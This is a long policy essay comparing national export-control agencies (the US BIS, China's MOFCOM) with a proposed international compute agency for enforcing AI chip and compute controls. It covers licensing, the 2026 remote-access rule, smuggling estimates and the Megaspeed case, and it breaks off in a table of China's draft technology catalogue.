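# Whether national export control agencies or a new international body should enforce AI compute controls

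## What are AI compute controls, and who could enforce them?

AI compute controls are legal limits on who may have advanced AI chips, or on how much computing power ("compute") anyone may use for AI and for what purpose. Compute comes mostly from specialised chips in data centres. Developers use it for training, which builds a model by adjusting billions of numbers (its "weights") based on large amounts of data, and for inference, which runs the finished model to answer questions or carry out tasks. Engineers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer.

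National agencies enforce these controls today, mostly at the border. The two most important are the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls on goods with both civilian and military uses, and China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM), which licenses exports of controlled goods and technologies. Several researchers have proposed giving some or all of this work to a new intergovernmental body, an international compute agency. They usually model it on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons.

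### Why compute can be controlled at all

Anyone who has data or algorithms can easily copy them, but a chip is a physical object that someone has to manufacture, ship, power and cool, and that an inspector can count.

Very few firms can make advanced AI chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) puts the number of fabrication plants necessary for AI chip production at under 20. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) compares the supply chain with the one for nuclear goods, which governments have controlled for decades. Each item on the control list of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, through which governments coordinate nuclear exports, has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have between one and three.

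Developers also gather their chips in a few places, because chips that train one model together must exchange data constantly. Belfield estimates that if past growth continued, the largest training run of 2030 would need tens of millions of chips and about 5 gigawatts of power, as much as a city of a million people uses. A training run of that size would be hard to hide, and only five to ten companies could afford it.

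The argument assumes that frontier training will stay large and in one place, but neither is certain. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of about three each year, so a model that took 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips in 2022 would have taken roughly 1,000 in 2024. Researchers have also made progress on splitting one training run across distant sites. A government set on cheating could divide 100,000 chips among 20 data centres, each drawing about 6 megawatts. Around 500 data centres worldwide are already larger than that, with more than 10 megawatts of capacity. For this reason Scher and Thiergart would track chips from the factory onwards rather than search for secret data centres. Belfield grants that large gains in algorithms or distributed training would remove much of the case for building institutions around compute.

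### Export controls and compute caps

An export control requires government permission before chips, chipmaking equipment or technology go to a foreign country or customer. A compute cap limits the size of training runs or data centres, at home as well as abroad. This difference matters for the choice of enforcer. A US export control leaves an American developer free to train as large a model as it can pay for. A cap would bind that developer first, and the developer's government would want to know whether anyone was holding its rivals to the same limit.

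Take a cap of 10^26 FLOP, a one followed by 26 zeros. That is about five times the compute that Belfield gives for OpenAI's GPT-4, and by 2024 the figure had become a common line above which governments wanted extra scrutiny of a model (a trigger for reporting and testing, not a prohibition). To turn it into chips and months, one can use the formula in the European Union's guidelines for its AI Act:

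C = N × L × H × U

The total compute of a run in FLOP is C = N × L × H × U, where N is the number of chips, L the length of the run in seconds, H the peak speed of one chip and U the utilisation, meaning the average share of peak speed that the chips deliver. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on a family of language models, applies the formula to Nvidia's B200 chip, with a peak speed of 2.25 × 10^15 FLOP per second. A utilisation of 40% is a fair guess, because *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) assumes that figure for the largest runs and *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) cites 38 to 43% for the training of Meta's Llama 3.1. One B200 then performs about 7 × 10^21 operations in 90 days, so reaching 10^26 would take roughly 14,000 chips running for three months.

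Half as many chips would need six months, and 5,000 chips about eight and a half. Limiting the size of data centres therefore does not by itself limit the size of training runs, because a developer with fewer chips can train for longer. The amount of computing also depends on how fully the chips are used. The Thomson developers put utilisation at 85% for one stage of training on 128 chips. If a large cluster could match that, fewer than 7,000 B200s would reach 10^26 operations in three months. An enforcer that knows only how many chips a company owns can therefore estimate its computing only to within a factor of two.

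The threshold will also change over time. Belfield describes it as meant to rise, so that it always catches the few largest models. But if the purpose is to keep everyone below a dangerous level of ability, the threshold has to fall. If training efficiency triples each year, a model that needs 10^26 FLOP today will need about 10^25 in two years. Somebody has to decide which purpose the cap serves and keep revising the threshold to match.

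A ceiling on training also does not limit inference, which has become a serious gap now that companies use existing models to do AI research. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) propose limiting what companies use compute for. Under one of their options, a company would have to use perhaps 70% of its compute to serve outside customers and 25% for safety work whose code and results it publishes, leaving 5% for everything else, including making models more capable. Auditors with deep access inside each company would check the split, which is far more intrusive than counting chips at a port.

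### The six jobs of enforcement

Suppose a company wants to send 14,000 B200 chips to a data centre abroad. Somebody must already have written the rules, including the definition of a controlled chip, which the United States had to revise after its first attempt. Somebody then decides whether to grant a licence for the export, and on what conditions. (Under a cap, the licence would be for a training run or a data centre.) Somebody keeps a record of where the chips are. Belfield suggests a unique identifier for every advanced chip, a registry, and random audits of the chain of custody. If chips go missing, somebody has to detect it, somebody has to judge whether the cause was a clerical error, a dishonest reseller or a government's deliberate policy, and somebody has to punish the culprit with a fine, a prosecution or the loss of future supply.

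One state can handle rule-writing, licensing, record-keeping, detection, judgement and punishment, with an agency working alongside customs officers, prosecutors and courts. Between states, these tasks are divided. An international body might keep the registry and inspect data centres but have no power to fine anyone. Technical writing on compute agreements has concentrated on detection, and Scher and Thiergart expressly set enforcement aside. However, a government that would accept foreign inspections may well refuse to let a foreign body rule on whether it has complied.

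Enforcers can detect violations in three ways. They can observe from outside, using satellite images, electricity data, intelligence and whistleblower reports. This doesn't require the suspected state's consent, but it is likely to miss small, scattered sites. Inspectors can also go on site to count chips and set up cameras, which Scher and Thiergart think could start immediately wherever governments grant access. The third way is to use mechanisms in the hardware. A chip can give evidence of its location by responding to signals from servers around the world, because the delay in each response limits how far away it can be. A tamper-proof processor attached to the chip could compare the contents of the chip's memory with the work its owner declared. These mechanisms reduce the need for visits by foreign inspectors, but anyone who extracts the chip's secret key can fake its location, and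 in 2024 most of the designs were still years from use.

### The range of possible enforcers

At one end of the range, a single national agency does all six jobs under its own country's law, as BIS does for American chips. Next, several national agencies coordinate by aligning their control lists, sharing intelligence and refusing the same customers, but each enforces only its own rules. Further along the range, national agencies still license and punish, while an international body checks that they do so properly. Belfield proposes a version of this in which an International AI Agency would monitor each country's domestic regulation, and a companion treaty would bar countries without a certified regime from importing advanced chips.

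The most far-reaching option is an international compute agency that could refuse a licence or halt a training run without waiting for a national regulator. The Toda Peace Institute proposes something close to this in an essay on the limits of a coalition of democracies. It calls for a body with legitimacy beyond any one coalition and the authority to certify the most dangerous systems and, where necessary, restrict them.

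How strict a rule is and who enforces it are separate choices, though the two tend to be linked. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes halting dangerous advances in AI capability while keeping today's safe applications available. A single country can deny chips to another, but it cannot stop AI training worldwide on its own.

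The best argument for national enforcement is that export control agencies already exist and have legal power over the firms concerned. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, credits US export controls with helping to preserve the democracies' lead in compute. Even Scher and Thiergart, who write about international agreements, accept that strong export controls and very strong security around model weights might make such agreements unnecessary, at least in the short term.

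The best argument for an international body is that a national agency can't bind a rival country's developers, and the rival won't trust the agency's claims about its own developers. A body with inspectors from both countries could give each one evidence that the other was keeping to the limit. Without that evidence, neither has much reason to slow down. The body could also be accountable to the many countries that build no frontier AI but would still suffer from an accident with it.

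### Why the question became practical in 2026

Calls to slow AI development date back to at least 2023, when a well-known open letter asked for a six-month pause. In 2026, AI companies began making such calls themselves and asking for international institutions. In June, Anthropic said that slowing global development would probably be good if it were possible, citing signs that its models were helping to build their successors. Gizmodo reported that OpenAI had joined Anthropic in calling for an international AI watchdog.

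On 28 July employees of the leading AI developers published a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier". Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces it in full in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* and counts 1,224 signatories, including Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki. Both companies endorsed it. The signatories wrote that AI companies could be close to automating AI research, that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the means to slow down together. They asked the US government to support international work on the technical and institutional tools that a deliberate slowdown would require, but did not ask anyone to slow down. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) used game theory to describe the companies' position, in which each might prefer that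 all slow down but none can risk going first.

The statement leaves open who would control the tools. Dean Ball of OpenAI, one of the signatories, thought the United States and China would be enough to begin with. A week later, Lifland and colleagues argued for starting in the United States. They thought the US government could require its companies to slow down immediately, with almost no preparation, and that this would also slow China because Chinese developers would have weaker American models to learn from or steal. They wanted international pacing to follow as early as possible.

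In September the company heads went further. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for a slowdown in three steps: outside evaluators working inside each company, coordination among developers in democratic countries, and, as far as possible, coordination with authoritarian governments. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that Elon Musk of SpaceXAI, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed the essay within nine hours. Amodei also argued that democracies acting alone can slow down only by as much as their lead over China, since Chinese projects that had not slowed would otherwise overtake them.

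Only the third step needs an enforcer across borders, and Amodei's ideas for it vary in how much enforcement they would require. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) lists them in order of difficulty. The easiest is a ban on narrow and plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Agreeing to test models before release, possibly through a global standards body, would be harder. The hardest is a "speed limit" on AI systems that improve themselves, which Amodei compared with the Cold War treaties that capped missile numbers. Those treaties covered things that each side could count. Compute is the nearest equivalent in AI, though the arithmetic above suggests it is a rougher measure of danger than missile numbers.

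Many people doubted Anthropic's motives for proposing to slow the AI race. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning that race and asked whether the industry should police itself. The doubt is partly reasonable, but it is a reason not to leave enforcement to the companies. Enforcement by national agencies or an international body would partly address it.

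Governments moved much less than the companies asked. *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (Forlini, 2026) cites experts who did not expect the American and Chinese presidents to agree on a slowdown when they met that month. The White House did take steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. It also signed an accord with six AI companies on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary.

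Any enforcer would inherit a difficulty from the companies' own position, which combines restricting chip sales to China with seeking its cooperation on safety. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that on the day of Amodei's first essay, Anthropic's policy chief, Sarah Heck, called on the government to block sales of the most advanced chips to China. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, again paired coordination with China on safety with "holding the line on export controls". BIS would thus keep refusing chips to the country whose consent an inspection regime most needs. Scher and Thiergart see an advantage in such controls, because fewer governments have to join an agreement when fewer countries hold large stocks of chips. In Chinese state media, Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety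 slowdown* (2026) said the real motive for the slowdown was "maintaining market dominance".

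## How does the US Bureau of Industry and Security enforce chip controls, and how much gets past it?

BIS relies on sellers to ask permission before exporting, and on inspectors and prosecutors to catch those who don't. Suppose that in December 2026 an American server maker agrees to sell 125 servers, each with eight Nvidia B200 chips, for $50 million to a data-centre company in Malaysia that plans to rent out the computing power. A thousand chips are far too few for a frontier training run, but the order could pass through every stage of US enforcement.

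### One shipment, from order to penalty

BIS gets its power to block chip sales from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Congress had let the earlier statute lapse, so for most of the time since 1994 presidents had kept export controls in force by declaring national emergencies. The 2018 Act made the authority permanent. It allows the Commerce Department to list sensitive goods, require licences for them, investigate violations and impose fines, and it leaves the courts little room to review the rules. It does not give BIS authority over AI training runs inside the United States.

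The exporter first classifies the goods. BIS rates chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length, in bits, of the numbers it processes. A B200 performs about 2,250 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 36,000, above the main control threshold of 4,800. The B200 therefore falls under entry 3A090 of the US control list, and a server containing it falls under 4A090.

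These chips are made in Taiwan, and the seller could have the servers assembled there and shipped to Malaysia without entering the United States. US law would still cover them through the foreign direct product rule, which applies to a foreign-made item if its maker used certain American technology or software, or made it in a plant whose essential equipment derives from them. Nearly every advanced chip plant depends on American tools, so the rule covers nearly every advanced AI chip. BIS used it against the Chinese company Huawei in 2020 and wrote a version for AI chips in 2022. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) extended the approach to more chipmaking equipment. The rule gives a national agency nearly worldwide jurisdiction without a treaty, but only as long as foreign factories need American tools.

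Next the exporter checks the buyer's name against the Entity List, which names foreign companies, institutes and people that the US government considers a threat to its security or foreign policy. Selling controlled goods to any of them requires a licence, which BIS usually refuses. Officials from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes Treasury add names by majority vote but must agree unanimously to remove them. A listed company can get around this check by trading through an affiliate with a different name. In September 2025 BIS extended the restrictions to firms at least half owned by listed ones. Six weeks later, during a trade truce with Beijing, it suspended the change until 9 November 2026 (Federal Register, 2025).

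Since November 2026 the Malaysian order has needed a licence even if the buyer's own name is not on a restricted list. BIS sends the application to the Defense, State and Energy departments, which have 30 days to respond, and it treats no response as consent. If the departments disagree, the chair of an interagency committee decides. The chair is an official from Commerce, which also has the job of promoting American exports. A department that objects can appeal to a committee of assistant secretaries, which votes by majority, then to a cabinet-level board and finally to the President.

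A licence usually carries conditions. These might forbid resale and require the buyer to screen its own customers and admit inspectors. When the exporter ships the servers, it files an electronic declaration, which customs officers can compare with the licence.

BIS may then carry out an end-use check, in which an officer visits the data centre, compares serial numbers with the paperwork and asks who uses the machines. BIS has only a few such officers abroad, and they need the host government's cooperation. A check shows only where the servers are that day. The buyer could move them a month later, and BIS would find out only through a second visit, a tip-off, intelligence or a technical means of locating the chips.

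If something looks wrong, BIS special agents investigate, often with the FBI or customs investigators. The agency can impose a civil fine of about $375,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, so the maximum for this order would be $100 million. For deliberate violations, the Justice Department can seek up to 20 years in prison. BIS can also bar a company from receiving any American goods, which could be worse than the fine for a data-centre operator that runs on Nvidia chips. These penalties are much less of a threat to a middleman who has no assets in the United States and never travels there.

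### The rules from 2022 to early 2026

BIS has had to enforce rules that changed almost every year. On 7 October 2022, the Biden administration barred American designers such as Nvidia and AMD from selling their best AI chips to China. CSIS's *Choking off China’s Access to the Future of AI* called this a landmark in US-China relations. The rule covered chips that both computed fast and exchanged data quickly with other chips. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* argues that BIS put too much weight on the speed of data exchange, because manufacturers could lower or understate it. Nvidia lowered it, and for about a year legally sold China versions of its chips that computed almost as fast as the originals. BIS also underestimated how far a developer could get by using larger numbers of weaker chips.

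A year later BIS closed the gap with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which dropped the data-exchange test and relied on processing performance. The update also required a licence for sales to companies headquartered in China, wherever they would use the chips.

In January 2025, shortly before leaving office, the Biden administration tried to extend chip controls to the whole world. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the diffusion rule, sorted countries into tiers and would have limited how much computing power most of them could import. It also placed controls on the weights of the most advanced closed models, those trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. BIS would in effect have allocated compute worldwide while answering only to the US government. Chip companies and allied governments protested,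 and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

The withdrawal left a muddle, because the diffusion rule had rewritten some of the older provisions, and exporters could not be sure which of them still applied. It took BIS a year to answer one basic question, whether a Chinese company's subsidiary in, say, Singapore still needed a licence. On 31 May 2026 the agency confirmed that it did, as the law firm Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains. (D:5 is the group of countries under a US arms embargo, including China.)

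By then the administration had loosened the rules on direct sales. Until January 2026, BIS presumed it would deny applications to export advanced AI chips to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced that presumption with case-by-case review for chips below a TPP of 21,000. Nvidia's H200, at about 15,800, falls under that limit, while the B200 exceeds it. Under the new policy, shipments to China and Macau may not exceed half the volume of the same product shipped to American customers, production for China may not displace production for Americans, and the Chinese buyer must screen its users to keep prohibited parties from logging in remotely. Every shipment must also pass through the United States for testing by an independent laboratory.

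That detour also let the government take its 25% charge. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so the administration imposed the charge as a tariff when the chips arrived from Taiwan on their way to China. The government that judges whether a sale endangers national security now earns money when the sale goes ahead. This doesn't necessarily corrupt any single decision, but foreign governments will notice it when the United States asks them to turn down similar business.

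### The November 2026 rule on remote access

A Chinese company that can't import a chip may still be able to rent one in another country. US law long allowed this. BIS wrote in a January 2009 opinion, reaffirmed in 2014, that supplying computing power over a network is not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update* describes how iFlyTek, a speech-recognition company on the Entity List, rented access to Nvidia's A100 chips through third parties. By 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* was calling remote access the "path of least resistance" for companies under restrictions.

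On 12 January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a remedy, the Remote Access Security Act. It would give BIS direct power to regulate foreigners' use of controlled chips over the internet, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026). Without waiting for the Senate, the administration issued the rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. That rule regulates the chips, which BIS already controlled, according to who will use them.

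According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule requires a licence from anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips anywhere in the world if they know that the chips will go into a data centre providing "significant" compute to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another embargoed country. Significant means more than 12 million TPP in total, which is about 333 B200s (at 36,000 TPP each) or some 760 H200s. The data centre in the Malaysian example would cross that threshold by renting a third of its thousand chips to Chinese-owned customers.

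The threshold is so low that a developer with 333 B200s, at the 40% utilisation assumed earlier, would need more than ten years to reach 10^26 FLOP. The rule adds together sites that are linked to work as one, because a customer could otherwise stay below the threshold at each of several data centres. Renting from several unconnected operators might still keep a customer below it, but chips scattered this way are much better suited to running finished models than to training a large one.

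The rule also applies if a data centre changes its customers after the chips arrive. An operator that bought servers to serve Malaysian banks would need a licence before transferring them to serve Chinese developers above the threshold, even if the original exporter had done nothing wrong. The rule also covers chips built into a foreign product. Data centres that already had such customers got 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". BIS threatens future supply because it has little hold over servers that have already arrived, but operators that want the next generation of chips have good reason to comply.

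The order to Malaysia fell under the second part of the rule, which requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. BIS considers these countries to have a higher than normal risk of diversion. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) lists the exceptions. Companies headquartered in the United States need no licence in the five countries if they file monthly reports, and the recommendation systems of online shops and social media are exempt. A Malaysian firm and an American one in the same industrial park in Johor therefore face different rules, and Malaysia's government had no vote on this. BIS also warned that it would watch for governments that tolerate evasion, and could respond with import restrictions or further licence requirements.

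The rule tightened checks on factories that make or package chips for designers in the affected countries, and formally repealed most of the diffusion rule. Morrison Foerster points out that BIS made "contestable" claims about whether some earlier rentals to Chinese companies had been legal. An operator that relied on the 2009 opinion may now have to worry about its past business as well as its future supply.

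These controls will be harder to enforce than a ban on shipments, because customs officers cannot see who logs in to a server in Johor. BIS will depend on operators to find out who ultimately owns their customers and to keep honest records, and on exporters to ask for those records. Deliberate ignorance is not a safe defence, though, because export law treats sellers who were aware that a violation was highly probable as having known about it.

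The administration also made the rule in an unusual way. BIS issued it without prior notice and accepted public comments only once it was in force. Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) traces the lack of prior notice and comment to Commerce's authority under the 2018 Act. BIS also did not write the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) attributes the text to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS," a fellow of the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan. BIS has most of the expertise in what can be enforced, so its absence from the drafting is a reason to expect revisions.

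### Megaspeed and Jensen Huang

The rule appeared during a scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore company that runs data centres with Nvidia chips and that US officials suspect of passing some of them to China. The most reliable account of the investigation is a joint statement by the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026), issued on 16 November. Commerce opened an investigation in 2024 after its monitoring picked up suspicious activity. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia stopped selling to the company. That same month, BIS agents and Singaporean police carried out an on-site end-use check and interviewed Megaspeed's then chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department later took over the criminal side of the investigation. The statement announces no charges against Megaspeed and refers to "any criminal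 conduct that may have occurred".

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, resigned in November 2026 after admitting an affair with Alice Huang (no relation). Associated Press' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns after his affair raises national security concerns* (2026) relays a New York Times report that US intelligence agencies had concluded she was feeding information to Beijing. China has denied trying to ensnare him, and President Trump said that the FBI was investigating. CBS News' *A look at the investigations involving Nvidia, Jensen Huang and Megaspeed* (2026) reported on 25 November that he had been reinstated.

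Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, testified to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026), he said that he had never given Alice Huang confidential information and had not believed that Megaspeed was diverting chips. He also said that Nvidia had developed technology to help detect smuggling, but that no company could stop it alone. Under questioning, he told the committee's chairman, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). The committee also authorised a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department enforces the controls, in case he did not appear voluntarily on 17 December.

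No one has yet proven that Megaspeed sent chips to China. The company said in December 2025 that there was "no evidence" of it, and in November 2026 it promised to cooperate with investigators. Singapore corporate records cited by the Associated Press show Megaspeed's assets growing about 90-fold between late 2023 and 2024, to almost $3 billion, and its revenue rising from nothing to $294 million. The on-site check did not come until mid-2025. Seventeen months later, Megaspeed announced that it had hired an American law firm to conduct a "comprehensive census" of its chips. The investigators may have made their own count and kept it confidential to protect the criminal case. If they haven't, the most basic question about the shipment, where the chips are, has gone unanswered for much of the chips' useful life.

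### Prosecutions and fines

In the joint statement, the government reports that prosecutors have charged 17 defendants in six investigations since January 2025 over the alleged smuggling of "billions of dollars' worth of semiconductors".

In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that a Houston company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips. In March 2026 prosecutors in New York charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro Computer, but not the company itself, over about $2.5 billion of servers sold to a company in South-East Asia. Prosecutors allege that many of the servers ended up in China and that the defendants deceived inspectors about what was in the buyer's warehouse. If so, an end-use check can give false reassurance, as well as miss chips that are moved after the inspection.

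The large fines have mostly fallen on established companies with a presence in the United States. Cadence, which makes chip-design software, agreed in July 2025 to pay more than $140 million over sales to a Chinese military university. Commerce and Justice say that penalties across all export control cases have risen eighteen-fold compared with the Biden administration, but they give no totals, and the figure is hard to reconcile with the earlier record. BIS fined the disk-drive maker Seagate $300 million in 2023 for sales to Huawei, and eighteen times that fine alone would be $5.4 billion. The comparison may use averages or a selected period, but as published it isn't much use as a measure of enforcement.

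The number of prosecutions also can't show how much smuggling BIS misses. Six investigations in less than two years could mean that BIS is catching most of the large networks, or that large networks are so common that it would find some even if it missed most. Telling which is true requires an estimate of how much smuggling there is.

### How many chips reach China

The best-known estimate comes from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, which concluded in June 2025 that smugglers had probably brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The estimate is based largely on press investigations and accounts from people in the market, because no shipping data were available for the illegal trade. The top of the range is dozens of times the bottom, so quoting 140,000 on its own makes the figure sound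 much more certain than it is.

In July 2025 the Financial Times reported, based on sales contracts, company filings and interviews with people involved in the trade, that at least $1 billion of Nvidia's chips had reached China in the three months after Washington tightened its controls that spring. A server with eight B200s was selling there for about $490,000. At that price, $1 billion buys roughly 16,000 chips, or about 65,000 over a year at the same rate. That is within the range for 2024 but below its median. It is better read as a minimum, because it covers only the deals that reporters could document.

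The criminal cases of 2025 and 2026 give another rough minimum. If "billions" means at least $2 billion, prosecutors accuse the defendants of smuggling the equivalent of more than 30,000 chips at the same price, although charges can include shipments that never arrived.

A single case, Megaspeed, could change these figures substantially. Johnson cites reports that Alice Huang helped arrange $12 billion of deals between the company and Nvidia. That would buy nearly 200,000 chips at Financial Times prices (more at Nvidia's own), which exceeds the median estimate for all smuggling in 2024. Perhaps very few of them went to China. But if a handful of buyers this large account for most of the risk, we will learn little from adding up small cases, and any estimate of the true total will depend on what a few open investigations find.

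All these figures also leave out rented chips. Until November 2026, a Chinese developer could rent thousands of chips in Malaysia without smuggling any, so even a perfect count of diverted chips would have understated China's access to American compute.

### Does the leakage mean that the controls have failed?

Critics can point to four years of workarounds. Nvidia redesigned its chips to fit the first rule, Chinese firms rented what they couldn't buy, and smuggling reached a scale that Nvidia's chief executive now acknowledges. China also improved its own chipmaking. CSIS's history of the controls describes Huawei's surprise release in September 2023 of a phone with a 7-nanometre processor made in China, well beyond the 14-to-16-nanometre level where the controls were supposed to hold Chinese factories.

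The controls look much better when China's supply is compared with what it would have been without them. The research firm Omdia estimated that Microsoft alone bought 485,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips (the generation that includes the H100) in 2024, more than three times the median estimate of all the chips smuggled into China that year. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, had no obvious reason to make American policy look effective, but he said in 2024 that his company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips and had never been money.

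The controls also raised the price. The Financial Times put the Chinese price of a B200 server about 50% above the usual American one, which would add $25 million to the $50 million order in the Malaysian example. That is a modest cost for a large company or a government, and a buyer who thinks a frontier model is worth billions will pay it. The limit on quantity probably matters more. A smuggling network can move servers by the hundred, but it would struggle to fill a data centre that needs hundreds of thousands of identical chips, as well as spare parts and help from the manufacturer. If Belfield is right that the largest training runs will need tens of millions of chips by 2030, smuggling on the scale of 2024 would supply a tiny fraction of the chips for one.

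I think the reply holds if the aim is to keep China behind, but fails if the aim is to keep everyone below a fixed limit. If the chips smuggled in 2024 were H100s, about 32,000 of them could perform 10^26 operations in three months at 40% utilisation. The lowest estimate of the number smuggled, 10,000 chips, would need about ten months. The median estimate would be enough for four of the three-month runs at once, if one developer gathered all the chips. Export controls can let through a tenth of a rival's demand and still preserve most of a lead, but a compute cap fails to limit a determined developer who can get 32,000 chips.

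Licensed sales could soon matter more than smuggling, and because the White House has chosen to allow them, China's supply would grow even if BIS caught every smuggler. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that the H200 policy gives China high-end chips it would not otherwise have, under conditions that are hard to enforce. If American customers took 400,000 H200s, the 50% condition would allow 200,000 to go to China and Macau, again more than the median estimate for smuggling in 2024.

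## What could China's Ministry of Commerce enforce?

China does not make the best AI chips, so MOFCOM cannot withhold them as BIS does. It controls exports of other things foreign companies need, above all the rare-earth metals used in magnets, motors and chipmaking machines. In October 2026 it proposed also controlling exports of the know-how behind China's strongest AI models. Its legal powers resemble those of BIS and cover only exports, which limits how much it could do to enforce a compute cap.

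### Controls on goods and controls on know-how

MOFCOM works under two sets of rules. One covers dual-use items, meaning goods, services and technologies with both civilian and military uses. Under the Export Control Law, in force since December 2020, the ministry can require a licence for anything on its control list, put an unlisted item under temporary control for up to two years, and cut off foreign buyers it considers a threat. Its investigators can enter business premises, copy records and seize goods. An exporter who sells without a licence faces a fine of five to ten times the value of the deal, if the deal is worth more than 500,000 yuan (about $70,000). The fine for a $50 million order would be at least $250 million, while the maximum civil fine in the United States for the same order would be $100 million.

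The State Council, China's cabinet, issued detailed regulations on dual-use items in 2024. They allow MOFCOM to claim control over goods made abroad that contain certain Chinese items or were made using certain Chinese technology. The second power closely resembles the American foreign direct product rule.

The other set of rules covers know-how. MOFCOM and the Ministry of Science and Technology keep a catalogue of technologies that are banned from export or need an export licence. The catalogue matters for AI because a company can transfer technology abroad without shipping any goods, by selling a patent, licensing its software or accepting a foreign owner. In August 2020, while the US government was pressing the Chinese company ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business, the two ministries added personalised recommendation algorithms to the catalogue, which gave the Chinese government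 a veto over the sale.

### How an application moves through the system

Suppose a factory in Ningbo wants to sell magnets containing dysprosium, a controlled rare earth, to a German motor maker. It applies through Zhejiang's provincial commerce department, submitting the contract, a technical description and a statement from the German buyer about who will use the magnets and for what. The department passes the application to MOFCOM in Beijing, which decides alone or with other ministries. MOFCOM has 45 working days, not counting time spent consulting experts or verifying the end use. If a sale could seriously affect national security, the State Council makes the final decision.

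Customs officers then enforce the decision at the port. MOFCOM's 2026 licensing catalogue for dual-use items (2025), issued jointly with customs, lists the items for which they must see a licence. Without one, the goods don't clear customs, according to the trade site Zhongshen. If officers suspect that a shipment declared as ordinary goods is a controlled item, they can hold it while MOFCOM decides. In April 2026, according to the Shenzhen commerce centre's *Weekly Report on Trade Measures and Legal Services* (2026), customs also added two fields to the export declaration where exporters must identify controlled goods.

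Provincial officials have more say over technology. A company that wants to export a restricted technology applies to the provincial commerce department, which reviews the trade side while the science department reviews the technical side. They have 30 working days to decide. If they approve, the company may start serious negotiations with its buyer, and once it has a signed contract, it must apply again for the export licence.

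Customs can do little to stop the export of a model's weights, because they can be sent over the internet. The ministry relies partly on banks and tax offices. *MOFCOM Explains the Revision of the Export Technology Catalogue* (Xie and Huang, 2026) reports that exporters of controlled solar technology need the licence for foreign-exchange, banking and tax formalities as well as for customs. Such checks can stop an open sale, but not an engineer who copies the files in secret and bypasses these formalities.

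### The draft catalogue of October 2026

On 16 October 2026 the two ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the catalogue, 23 of them in AI and the rest in solar power and biomedicine. MOFCOM's Announcement No. 48 (2026) invited comments until 15 November. The draft would ban exports of 14 of the 40 technologies and require licences for the other 26.

Rong (2026), in *China's "AI Ban" Shakes the World*, goes through the technical thresholds in the annex, and Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) adds some of the chip and information-processing items. The main AI proposals are these:

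| Technology | Export ban | Licence required |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber tools | AI that generates and mutates malicious code | AI-assisted discovery of software vulnerabilities |
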